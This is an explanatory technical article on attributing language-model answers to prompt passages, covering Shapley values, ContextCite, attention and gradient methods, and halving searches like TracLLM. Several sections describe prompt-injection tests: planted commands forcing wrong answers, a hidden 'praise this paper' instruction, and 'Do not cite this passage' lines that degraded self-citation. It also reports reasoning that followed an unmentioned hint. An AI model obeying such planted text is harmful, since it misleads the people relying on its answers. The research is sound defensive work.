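Removing one passage at a time misses the influence of passages that duplicate each other. Suppose a claims handler asks how long customers have to report storm damage. The home policy and a staff bulletin both give 21 days, and the model never saw the figure in training. The model gives the answer "21 days" a probability of 0.98 with both passages in the prompt, 0.97 with only one and 0.02 with neither. Removing either passage alone therefore lowers the probability by just 0.01. An auditor who saw only these scores would conclude that neither passage mattered.

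The same thing happens outside text. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) tested an image generator that had two equivalent sources for some characters. Removing one source left the character recognisable, but removing both made it disappear. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leave-one-out scores also collapse in teams of AI agents if every agent has a clone that can do its work.

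Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by considering every order in which the sources could enter the prompt. The score of a source is the average amount it adds on arrival:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{s_i\})-f(B_i^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is one ordering of the *d* sources, and $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of sources that come before $s_i$ in it. Two passages have two orderings. If the policy comes first, it raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97, a gain of 0.95. If it comes second, it adds only 0.01. Its score is the average, 0.48. The bulletin also scores 0.48, and the two scores add up to 0.96, the difference in probability between having both passages and having neither.

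Suppose instead that one passage sets a 21-day deadline for "category 2 events" and another lists storms as category 2. The model can give the deadline for storms only if it has both passages.

| | Two copies of one fact | Two facts needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| With only the first | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| With only the second | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| With neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
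| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interaction | −0.94 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out now gives each passage 0.96, so the scores add up to twice the total effect. The Shapley values are reasonable in both cases, but they are identical, which is a problem for the insurer. If the deadline changes, the insurer has to correct both copies in the first case but only one passage in the second. The last row distinguishes the two cases. It is the probability with both passages, minus the probabilities with each one alone, plus the probability with neither. It is negative when the passages can substitute for each other and positive when they work together.

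Exact Shapley values require a run for every possible subset of the sources, so the number of runs doubles with each additional source. Design A's five passages need only 32 runs, but an article of 98 sentences needs about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, therefore limits the exact calculation to small numbers of documents.

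### Estimating the scores from random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, estimates scores for many sources from a few runs, and later researchers have mostly measured their own methods against it. It works as follows:

1. Choose the statement to explain and split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each source to decide whether it stays. Repeat this to get *n* random ablation vectors.
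3. For each vector, run the model on the remaining text and record the probability *f(v)* of the original statement.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, $g(v)=\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so separate effects don't add up well near the limits. Log-odds have no limits.
5. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from the sources present, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.
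6. Read each coefficient as the score of its source.

The fit in step 5 is a standard statistical method called LASSO, which chooses the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-b-w\cdot v_j\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article, and 32 ablations were enough to attribute the answer. Ordinarily, 32 equations can't determine 98 unknowns, but they could here because two sentences produced nearly all of the effect and the penalty removed most of the others. The method relies on each statement typically depending on few sources, which was usually true in the summaries and answers that the researchers checked.

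With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets of news and Wikipedia articles. In tests with malicious instructions planted in documents, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A model was also better at checking its own answers when it saw only the sources with the highest scores instead of the whole text. An influential source that doesn't support the statement, such as the falling-tree clause, is a warning sign.

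Random removals partly solve the problem of duplicates. Both copies of the 21-day deadline are missing in about a quarter of the runs, so the fit can detect that they matter. With ten copies, all of them would be missing in only one run in 1,024.

The linear equation also can't represent interactions between passages. If engineers fit it without the penalty to all four combinations in either column of the table, each passage gets a coefficient of 3.89. With only one of the two copies, the equation predicts a probability of 0.85, but the true figure is 0.97. With only one of the two facts that are needed together, it predicts 0.125, but the true figure is 0.02.

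*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), one of several later improvements on ContextCite, replaces the coin tosses with a procedure that uses the results so far to choose which sources to keep next. After 40 runs on questions that need two documents, removing its top-ranked sentence lowered the average log-probability of the answer's tokens by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite's. The comparison isn't quite even, because ContextCite fitted a different measure of probability. In 78% of cases, the new method's top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. This is reassuring, although the annotators judged whether a sentence supported the answer, not whether it influenced the model.

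*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) accounts for interactions between sources by fitting a collection of decision trees to the results instead of a linear equation, then extracting the combinations of sources that matter. Its predictions of the model's output were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear fit, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. The method used between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ runs for *d* sources. For an article of 98 sentences, that is roughly 1,300 to 5,200 runs, or 40 to 160 times as many as in the Antarctica example. An insurer would be unlikely to pay for this on every answer, but it might for one that led to a court case.

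AttriBoT, TracLLM and the method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aim to make removals affordable in longer prompts.

### How often real documents repeat themselves

The table of two copies matters because duplicates are not rare. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked 154 questions about long PDF documents and found that about one in five depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the marked location. For financial reports, 14 of 26 questions did.

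They then gave four models six pages at a time, covered the marked location with a grey box, and asked again. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers about facts with copies, the model was still right when they covered one location but wrong when they covered all of them. In these cases, testing one location would have found no influence, even though the answer depended on the document. The percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers about facts with copies.

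ContextCite did better, but it split a fact's score among its copies. When a fact had a copy, the block of text at the marked location got about a third of its usual score, and its average rank fell from about 3rd to 13th. The scores of all the copies added up to about the usual total. An auditor who inspects only the top five passages could therefore miss every copy of the fact that produced the answer.

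When several passages state the same fact, the remedy is to find them all first and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for such passages, and removing the ones it found had 78% of the effect of removing every copy that annotators had marked. But the model found only 55% of the pages that contained a copy, and the method can't establish which copy the answer came from. If the policy and the bulletin both say 21 days, each possible removal (the policy, the bulletin or both) gives the same result whether the answer came from the policy or the bulletin.

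### Attention and gradients

Other methods estimate influence from the model's computation and need few or no extra runs. Before a language model writes each token, many small components called attention heads each assign a weight, called attention, to every earlier token. Software can save these weights while the model writes an answer. The obvious way to score a passage is to add up the attention its tokens received, averaged over all heads. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, this worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, another small model, so an engineer can't trust it on a new model without checking.

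Heads do different jobs, which may explain the difference. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a question about the shortest of a player's three field goals in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances in the article, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score of source $s_i$ is

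$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer $\ell$ paid to the source while the model wrote the statement, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers removed random parts of the prompt in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and chose the values that best predicted the changes in probability.

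Learning the coefficients takes 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Each new answer then takes less than half the compute of a run, so after about 2,000 answers AT2 has used less compute in total than ContextCite would with 32 runs per answer. Its scores were about as good as those from fits that used many removals, and they stayed good when the training examples came from a general collection instead of the task at hand. An insurer that switched to a new model would have to learn the coefficients again.

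A gradient measures how fast the answer's probability would change if the numbers that represent a token changed slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model, which is slower than a run and needs more memory. AT2 consistently outperformed gradients in the same tests. A gradient also describes the effect of small changes, not of a large one such as removing a passage. When the answer is already almost certain, as with the two copies of the deadline, the gradient may be close to zero for both copies.

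Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along a path from a blank input $x_0$ to the real input *x*:

$$A_i=(x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the model's score for the token being explained. The scores $A_i$ should add up to $F(x)-F(x_0)$, so engineers can use their sum as a check. Nguyen found that this check was unreliable on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changed along the path, so *F* was no longer smooth. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the error substantially.

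### Influence that passes through the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents write notes and messages over many steps. A passage can shape an early sentence that then shapes the answer. If engineers remove the passage but keep the reasoning fixed, they measure the passage's direct effect on the answer and miss its indirect effect through the reasoning.

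Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Thought Branches* how large that part can be. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of wrong answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

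The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. An auditor who read the reasoning would have found no mention of the hint, and one who removed the hint but kept the reasoning would have greatly underestimated the hint's influence.

Scores can also understate the prompt's influence. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on 120 questions and counted the model's own earlier words among the possible sources. Those words received 29% of the total score, and the question received 25%. But the earlier words may themselves depend on the prompt, so these scores don't show that the prompt mattered little. Nguyen calls that mistaken conclusion the self-attribution fallacy. If the model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help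 to predict "noir", but "black" is the reason for it.

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a way to trace such chains. They score every generated sentence against everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the scores for each sentence add up to 1. If $A_{tk}$ is the direct influence of item *k* on sentence *t*, the total influence of passage *j* is

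$$T_{tj}=A_{tj}+\sum_{k}A_{tk}\,T_{kj}$$

where the sum runs over the generated sentences that come before *t*.

Suppose the insurer's assistant first writes itself a note, "Fences are covered if the house is also damaged". The note gets 0.9 of its influence from the falling-tree clause and 0.1 from the storm section. The false exception in the answer then gets 0.8 of its influence from the note, 0.15 directly from the storm section and 0.05 directly from the falling-tree clause. A method that ignores the note would assign the storm section three times as much influence as the falling-tree clause. The graph also counts influence that passes through the note, so the total is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 for the falling-tree clause and 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23 for the storm section.

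Walker and Ewetz added these indirect paths to five existing scoring methods and tested them on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, the scores covered the relevant sentences 40% better on average. That measure assumes every relevant sentence should get roughly the same share of the credit, so it favours methods that spread credit out. Deletion tests don't have this bias, and the indirect paths improved every method on those too, by an average of 11% on one set of tests and 16% on another.

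The scaling can mislead auditors because it makes the scores for each sentence always add up to 1, so the graph attributes the whole answer to text in the prompt, even if the model took the answer from its weights. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any passage that made the answer less likely, such as a storm exclusion that the model overrode. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum over direct and indirect paths for models that reason about images.

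Long conversations in which a model uses tools raise the same difficulty. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline support agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attention method gave the highest score to the tool message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. The paper's method repeats the scoring on each message it finds, working backwards through the conversation. It led to an earlier message in which the agent decided the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's account of a health problem and an insurance field in the booking record.

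On one set of airline and retail conversations, such repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two scoring methods. But AI models wrote the reference answers, and humans checked a sample of them. The result therefore shows that the method finds where the information appeared, but not that changing the text there would have changed the reply.

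Some written reasoning has no effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely the final answer was after each reasoning step. The models often settled on an answer well before they stopped reasoning, frequently in a single step, and later steps did not change its probability. If the assistant quotes the storm exclusion in one of these later steps, the quotation is not evidence that the exclusion influenced the answer.

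### How researchers grade the scores

Nobody has a list of true influences to compare scores with, so researchers test whether the scores predict the effect of removing text. The top-*k* log-probability drop measures what happens when they remove the *k* sources with the highest scores:

$$\text{drop}_k=\ln p(R\mid C,Q)-\ln p(R\mid C\text{ without the top }k,\,Q)$$

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The result depends on *k*. For the two copies of the 21-day deadline, the drop is 0.01 if researchers remove one passage and 3.9 if they remove both. With *k* = 1, leave-one-out always gets the best possible result because it ranks sources by this same test.

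The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the sources. Researchers draw *m* random ablations and, for each one, add up the scores $\tau_i$ of the sources that remain. Then they check whether these sums put the ablations in the same order as the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(v_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{\tau\cdot v_j\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

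The LDS compares only the order of the predicted and actual results, so it can be 1 even when the scores are badly wrong. In the example of the two copies, with all four combinations as the test, the Shapley values of 0.48 correctly predict that both passages are best, one is worse and none is worst, so their LDS is 1. The leave-one-out scores of 0.01 predict the same order and also get an LDS of 1, although they imply that the passages hardly matter. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* notes that a high LDS for its own scores means that they order the results well, but each source's share of the credit may still be wrong.

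Neither measure can show which of two copies the model read, or whether the answer is true. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) adds that both measures, like most of the methods, rely on removing text, so a method can score well and still miss a passage whose content the model also learned in training. The paper proposes two more tests, which check for correct answers instead of probabilities. One keeps only the top-ranked sources, and the other removes them. If the model answers correctly in both tests, the sources are sufficient but not necessary. Copies produce this pattern when the model doesn't already know the fact.

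### What access each method needs

An auditor may have to choose a method by what the model's provider allows.

| Method | Cost of explaining one statement | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per source | Probability of a given text |
| Exact Shapley values | One run per subset of sources | Probability of a given text |
| ContextCite | 32 runs or more | Probability of a given text |
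| Pan and colleagues' method | 20 to 60 runs in their tests | Probability of a given text |
| Averaged attention | Little or nothing if the software saved the attention | Attention weights |
| AT2 | Less than half a run, after 64,000 to learn the coefficients | Attention weights |
| Gradients | One backward pass, or about 20 for integrated gradients | The model's parameters |
| Attribution graph | One round of scoring for each generated sentence | Same as the scoring method it uses |
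| New answers without the passage | Many runs per passage | Text output only |

The methods in the first four rows work on a closed model only if its provider returns the probability of an answer that the auditor supplies. Probabilities for text the model generates are not enough. Pan and colleagues say that many commercial services, but not all, expose token probabilities. Auditors can't access a closed model's attention or gradients.

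One way around this is to have an open model read the closed model's transcript. Tang and colleagues did this with conversations from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and still found most of the original sources by tracing back through the messages. But the open model's attention shows how that model would connect the messages, and GPT-4.1 may have connected them differently. The researchers also found 77% of the original sources in these conversations by repeatedly comparing text similarity, without access to any model's attention. Much of the success may therefore come from recognising related text, which is closer to finding support for an answer than to measuring what influenced it.

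If the model returns only text, the insurer can still remove a passage, ask the question many times, and count how often the false exception appears. Generating 100 answers with each of design A's five passages removed in turn, plus 100 with nothing removed, would cost about $3 for input at the Claude Fable 5.2 price. A rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 answers, so the insurer would easily detect the effect of the falling-tree clause but could miss a passage that changes one answer in twenty. Because the model reasons afresh each time, this method also measures influence that passes through the reasoning, which a score for the original wording can miss.

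## Measuring influence in very long prompts

Leave-one-out takes too much compute for routine use on a prompt as long as design B's. Researchers have found methods that need much less compute, but have tested them only on prompts far shorter than the insurer's archive.

### Why cost grows faster than length

A longer prompt raises the cost of leave-one-out in two ways, because there are more passages to remove and more text to process each time. With *n* passages of *L* tokens each, the number of input tokens is about

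$$n\times nL=n^2L$$

Design B has 1,500 times as many passages as design A, so leave-one-out needs 2.25 million times as many tokens, 7.5 billion instead of about 3,300. At Anthropic's list price of $8 per million tokens, that costs about $60,000. OpenAI charges $20 per million for long prompts to GPT-6 Astra, so leave-one-out would cost about $120,000 if the insurer trimmed its archive to 900,000 tokens to fit that model's window.

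Caching helps, but not enough. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing passage 4,000 doesn't change the computation for the first 3,999. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) saves and reuses that computation. In theory this halves the work, and in the paper's tests it made leave-one-out 1.6 times faster. If the insurer paid Anthropic's cached price of $0.20 per million tokens for half of its tokens, its bill would fall to about $31,000.

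### Searching by halves

A bigger saving comes from testing groups of passages before single ones. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built a search of this kind. To find the five most influential passages in the insurer's archive, it would work as follows:

1. Split the archive in half, then split the halves, and continue until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of about 940 passages.
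2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the answer.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half, which gives ten groups, and score them again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each group is a single passage.

The first round takes eight group tests, and each of the next ten rounds takes ten, so the search needs about 110 tests. Doubling the archive would add only one round.

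The costs below are illustrative. They are based on the $8 list price without caching and on the assumption that the provider returns the probability of a supplied answer.

| Method for design B | Runs | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 7,500 | 7.5 billion | $60,000 |
| Halving search, with the rest of the archive always in the prompt | 110 | 110 million | $880 |
| Halving search, with dropped groups left out of later prompts | 120 | 20 million | $160 |
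| The same search with Shapley values from 20 random orders | 2,200 | 230 million | $1,800 |
| ContextCite with 500 random removals | 500 | 250 million | $2,000 |
| Each passage tested alone with the question | 7,500 | 1.75 million | $14 |

The $160 search is cheap because its prompts shrink by about half in each round, but it can fail badly when passages duplicate each other. For example, the policy and the staff bulletin both give the 21-day deadline. If they fall into different groups, removing either group barely changes the answer's probability. The search may then drop both groups in the first round, and it never returns to a passage it has dropped.

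TracLLM avoids this by using Shapley values for the groups, which requires more computation. It also averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions, so the policy and the bulletin would get about 0.95 each instead of 0.48. This makes both easier to find, but the scores add up to nearly twice the true effect, so an auditor can't read them as shares of that effect.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage when the answer requires all of them, or when any one of them is enough to produce it. The search must also keep at least as many groups as there are responsible passages. If ten documents in the archive repeat the deadline, a search that keeps five groups can't return them all. The researchers' remedy is to remove the five passages it finds, check whether the answer has changed, and search again if it hasn't.

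### Tests with planted text

Researchers can test a search for influential passages only if they know which passages it should find, so they insert some themselves. One TracLLM test used documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer. The documents averaged about 11,200 words, or 112 passages. In five random places, the researchers inserted a command telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. Each method then had to pick the five passages most responsible for that answer.

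A second test used Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model received 50 retrieved passages, including some with false information that the researchers had planted in the collection. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) later ran a faster method on the same data. All of these tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Precision is the share of the five picks that contained planted text.

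| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Seconds | Precision, Natural Questions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.96 | 9 |

Gradients did about as well as random picks, which would score roughly 0.05 on MuSiQue and 0.10 on Natural Questions. Leave-one-out did little better, mainly because the researchers had planted several texts that could each produce the wrong answer, so removing one changed little. The method also failed on the shorter prompts, which suggests that length wasn't the main cause. Having several planted texts was also a problem for ContextCite, though a milder one. When each passage has a 50% chance of being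 kept, all five copies of a command are missing in only about 16 of 500 runs.

In self-citation, the researchers asked the model which passages had led to its answer. Precision was 0.22 on MuSiQue and 0.74 on Natural Questions. MuSiQue's prompts were longer, but the gap doesn't by itself show that length makes citations worse, because the researchers also planted different kinds of text. They planted commands to output a certain name in MuSiQue and false statements in Natural Questions, and a false statement looks more like a source for an answer than a command does. When GPT-4o, a more capable model, chose the citations, precision rose to 0.74 on MuSiQue and 0.88 on Natural Questions, which closed most of the gap. Self-citation is also easy to manipulate. After the researchers added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.56 and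 0.50, respectively.

Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time, and it would cost the insurer about $14. But it measures whether a passage would have been enough by itself, which can differ from its effect in the full prompt. It also often misses passages that work only together. The researchers tested this with two planted texts, one naming Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither text made the answer likely when tested alone, so the method found only 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%. The insurer would have the same difficulty with the two clauses about category 2 events.

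The best evidence that TracLLM finds real causes is a test in which researchers removed the passages it picked. With three copies of the command in each MuSiQue document, the model gave the wrong answer 77% of the time. After the researchers removed the five passages, the rate fell to 3%.

Still, planted text is easier to trace than most of what an auditor will look for. The commands contained the wrong answer word for word, and simply comparing each passage's text with the answer gave a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue. The false exception that came from the insurer's falling-tree clause doesn't appear in the clause itself, and none of these tests includes an error like that.

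They also give little evidence of how accuracy changes with length. TracLLM's precision was 0.96 on stories averaging 18,400 words, so it did not decline between 11,000 and 18,000 words. The archive is about 40 times as long as those stories, and even a low error rate can cause problems at that length. If a method wrongly gives a high score to one passage in 1,000, design A's five passages will almost never include such a mistake, but design B's 7,500 will include seven or eight. If the auditor reads only the top five passages, those mistakes could keep the falling-tree clause from being among them.

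### Attention from random samples

AttnTrace is much faster than TracLLM because it uses the model's attention weights instead of measuring how the answer's probability changes. It took 8 or 9 seconds on two of the datasets with 50 retrieved passages, 22 seconds on MuSiQue and 44 seconds on the longer stories.

The method differs from plain averaged attention in two ways. First, it uses only the five tokens in each passage that received the most attention. Models often concentrate their attention on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise. Second, it repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

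The samples help with duplicates. For each attention head, the weight on token *j* is

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}$$

where $\beta_j$ measures how well the token matches what the head is looking for. The weights add up to 1, so if *m* tokens match equally well, none can get more than $1/m$. Two copies of the 21-day deadline would therefore split the attention between them. In a 40% sample that includes the policy, the bulletin is missing about 60% of the time, and the policy then gets the attention that both would have shared.

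Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2, which learns a weight for each attention head, did less well in these tests than their own results suggested. Its precision was 0.87 on MuSiQue but 0.66 on Natural Questions, where plain averaged attention scored 0.87. The learned weights may not have suited Natural Questions.

The insurer couldn't run AttnTrace on its archive with the same settings and model. A 40% sample would be about 400,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B has a window of 128,000. Samples of 10% would fit, but with 30 samples, about 320 of the 7,500 passages would appear in none and score zero. Taking 100 samples would almost eliminate that problem and use only 10 million tokens in total. But two clauses that the model needed together would appear together in only about one of the 100 samples.

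### Smaller models as stand-ins

AttriBoT makes leave-one-out faster by combining caching with two other shortcuts. One is to score whole paragraphs first and then test sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

The other shortcut is to score with a smaller model. Liu and colleagues took answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used smaller Llama models to calculate how likely those answers were with each sentence removed. The resulting scores correlated with the large model's own at 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Engineers can also use the smaller model only to narrow the list, then score the remaining sentences with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's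 ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of those that most influenced the large model.

Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some tests. But Liu and colleagues graded AttriBoT by how closely its scores matched exact leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect match would give each copy of the 21-day deadline a score near zero.

### A number of runs that doesn't grow with length

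In November 2026, researchers from Google Research and Yale published a way to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* replaces the choice between keeping and removing a passage with a dial $w_i$, which is 0 when the passage is fully present and 1 when it is gone. The log-probability of the answer is then a function $\phi(w)$ of all the dials. Near the full prompt, it can be written as a series:

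$$\phi(w)=\phi(0)+T^{(1)}[w]+T^{(2)}[w,w]+T^{(3)}[w,w,w]+\dots$$

The first term after $\phi(0)$ is the gradient, which describes the effect of turning each dial slightly. Later terms describe how these effects change as the dials turn further and how the passages interact.

The algorithm turns all the dials together, each by a random amount. The standard procedure for computing gradients then returns information about every passage at once. Repeating this with new random amounts and averaging the results separates the passages' individual effects. It also estimates which scores are least certain and measures those exactly by removing the corresponding passages.

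The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the later terms of the series to shrink quickly. For every positive number *B*, the size of the *r*th term must satisfy

$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

If $\alpha$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, the algorithm can estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, up to a constant factor. The researchers also proved that no method that learns about the model only through such runs can guarantee the same accuracy with substantially fewer, unless it tests every passage. A method that uses the model's internal structure in some other way might do better.

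Each run still has to process the whole prompt and also calculate derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run. For an error of 0.05 on the paper's scale and a 90% chance of success, the settings in the proof require more than 10,000 runs. The insurer has only 7,500 passages, so the algorithm would test them one by one and save no runs. It would save a great many if the insurer wanted a score for each of the million tokens. Proofs often use larger constants than a method needs in practice, so experiments may show that far fewer runs are enough.

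The only experiment so far is too small to settle this. It used a model with 1 billion parameters and a single prompt of 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer. The first four terms of the series shrank, as stability requires, and eight random settings of the dials gave usable estimates. But the researchers had first used the gradient to identify the item with the answer, measured its effect exactly, and left it out of the random part, so they tested the new technique only on the other 11 items, which didn't matter much. They call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that testing all 12 items directly may be faster.

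Like AttriBoT, the method estimates leave-one-out scores, so it is no better at detecting duplicates. It also needs gradients and control over the model's attention, so it won't work on closed models.

### Proxies for closed models

An insurer that uses a closed model can have an open model score the passages instead. In the AttnTrace tests, Llama-3.1-8B did this for answers written by other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. When each MuSiQue document contained three copies of a planted command, GPT-5 gave the planted answer 60% of the time. That rate fell to zero after the researchers removed the five passages identified using Llama's attention.

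Since the new answers came from GPT-5, this is good evidence that Llama had found what influenced GPT-5. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word scientific paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it. Llama took 36 seconds and gave the highest score to the passage with the instruction.

But a planted command that works on GPT-5 will often work on Llama too, so the two models are likely to agree about it. Llama's precision was between 0.64 and 0.71 for all 12 models whose answers it traced, which suggests its scores depended mostly on the text and very little on which model wrote the answer. An auditor needs to know about cases where the models differ. The insurer's assistant had learned about fence exclusions in training. A proxy that hadn't would need to read the storm exclusion to answer "no", so it would wrongly report that the clause strongly influenced the assistant's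 answer.

AttriBoT's high correlations don't resolve this, because each proxy came from the same family as the large model and had learned from the same kind of data. To find out whether a proxy's scores hold for a closed model from another company, the insurer could test them on the closed model:

1. Take a sample of real answers, including wrong ones, and have the proxy rank the passages for each.
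2. Remove the top-ranked passages and have the closed model answer the question 100 times.
3. Remove the same number of random passages instead and repeat, to see how often the answer changes anyway.
4. Remove large groups of low-ranked passages and repeat. If the answer changes, the proxy has missed something.

Caching makes this affordable. The first run on each altered prompt costs about $8, but the next 99 reuse the cached text and cost 20 cents each. With 100 runs on the original prompt for comparison, the input for each question would cost about $110. If the second step has no effect, the proxy may have picked the wrong passages or missed their duplicates, and the fourth step can help determine which.

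The insurer could also do without a proxy by using a version of TracLLM made for models that return only text. It compares the wording of each new answer with that of the original answer. In a test with three planted commands, it found 90% of the planted passages for GPT-4o-mini. Small changes in the probability of an answer would be harder to detect this way, because each new answer is only one of many the model might have written.

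### The gap between tested lengths and current windows

No published attribution test appears to have used prompts of anywhere near a million tokens. The stories in the TracLLM and AttnTrace tests averaged about 23,000 to 31,000 tokens. The TracLLM researchers also measured computing time on artificial prompts of up to 40,000 words, where ordinary Shapley values took 18 times as long as their search, but they based this estimate on only one prompt and answer. Pan and colleagues used even shorter texts, of at most 40 segments, when they compared their scores with human annotations. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which presents a more elaborate relative of gradient methods, describes its full version as computationally demanding at 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows nearly halved the time but made the scores slightly less accurate.

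Capability tests already use prompts this long. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 26 models on prompts of varying lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 128,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 at a million. Seven models moved at least two places when the ranking included the longer prompts. If a model's abilities can change this much with length, results from a 30,000-token attribution test may not hold for the insurer's archive.

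A useful test would vary only the prompt's length. Researchers could plant the same texts in prompts of 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, ask the same model the same questions, and compare how often each method finds those texts. They should also include ordinary clauses that the model misreads, like the one about falling trees. The cheapest halving search costs $160 per question at a million tokens, so running it on 100 questions would cost about $16,000.

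## Telling the prompt's influence from what the model already knew

Removing text from a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a passage states a fact that the model also learned in training, the model can give the same answer without the passage, and a removal test then shows no influence. That is why removing the insurer's storm exclusion had no measured effect on the "no" in the fence answer, even though the exclusion supports it.

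### Why a supporting clause can score near zero

Suppose the assistant gives the "no" a probability of 0.97 with the storm exclusion in the prompt and 0.95 without it, so the clause's leave-one-out score is 0.02. The score would be the same whether the model didn't use the clause or took the answer from it but would otherwise have relied on the rule in its weights. The two copies of the 21-day deadline produced a similar result, which engineers could address by removing both at once. They can't do that here because one copy of the rule is in the weights.

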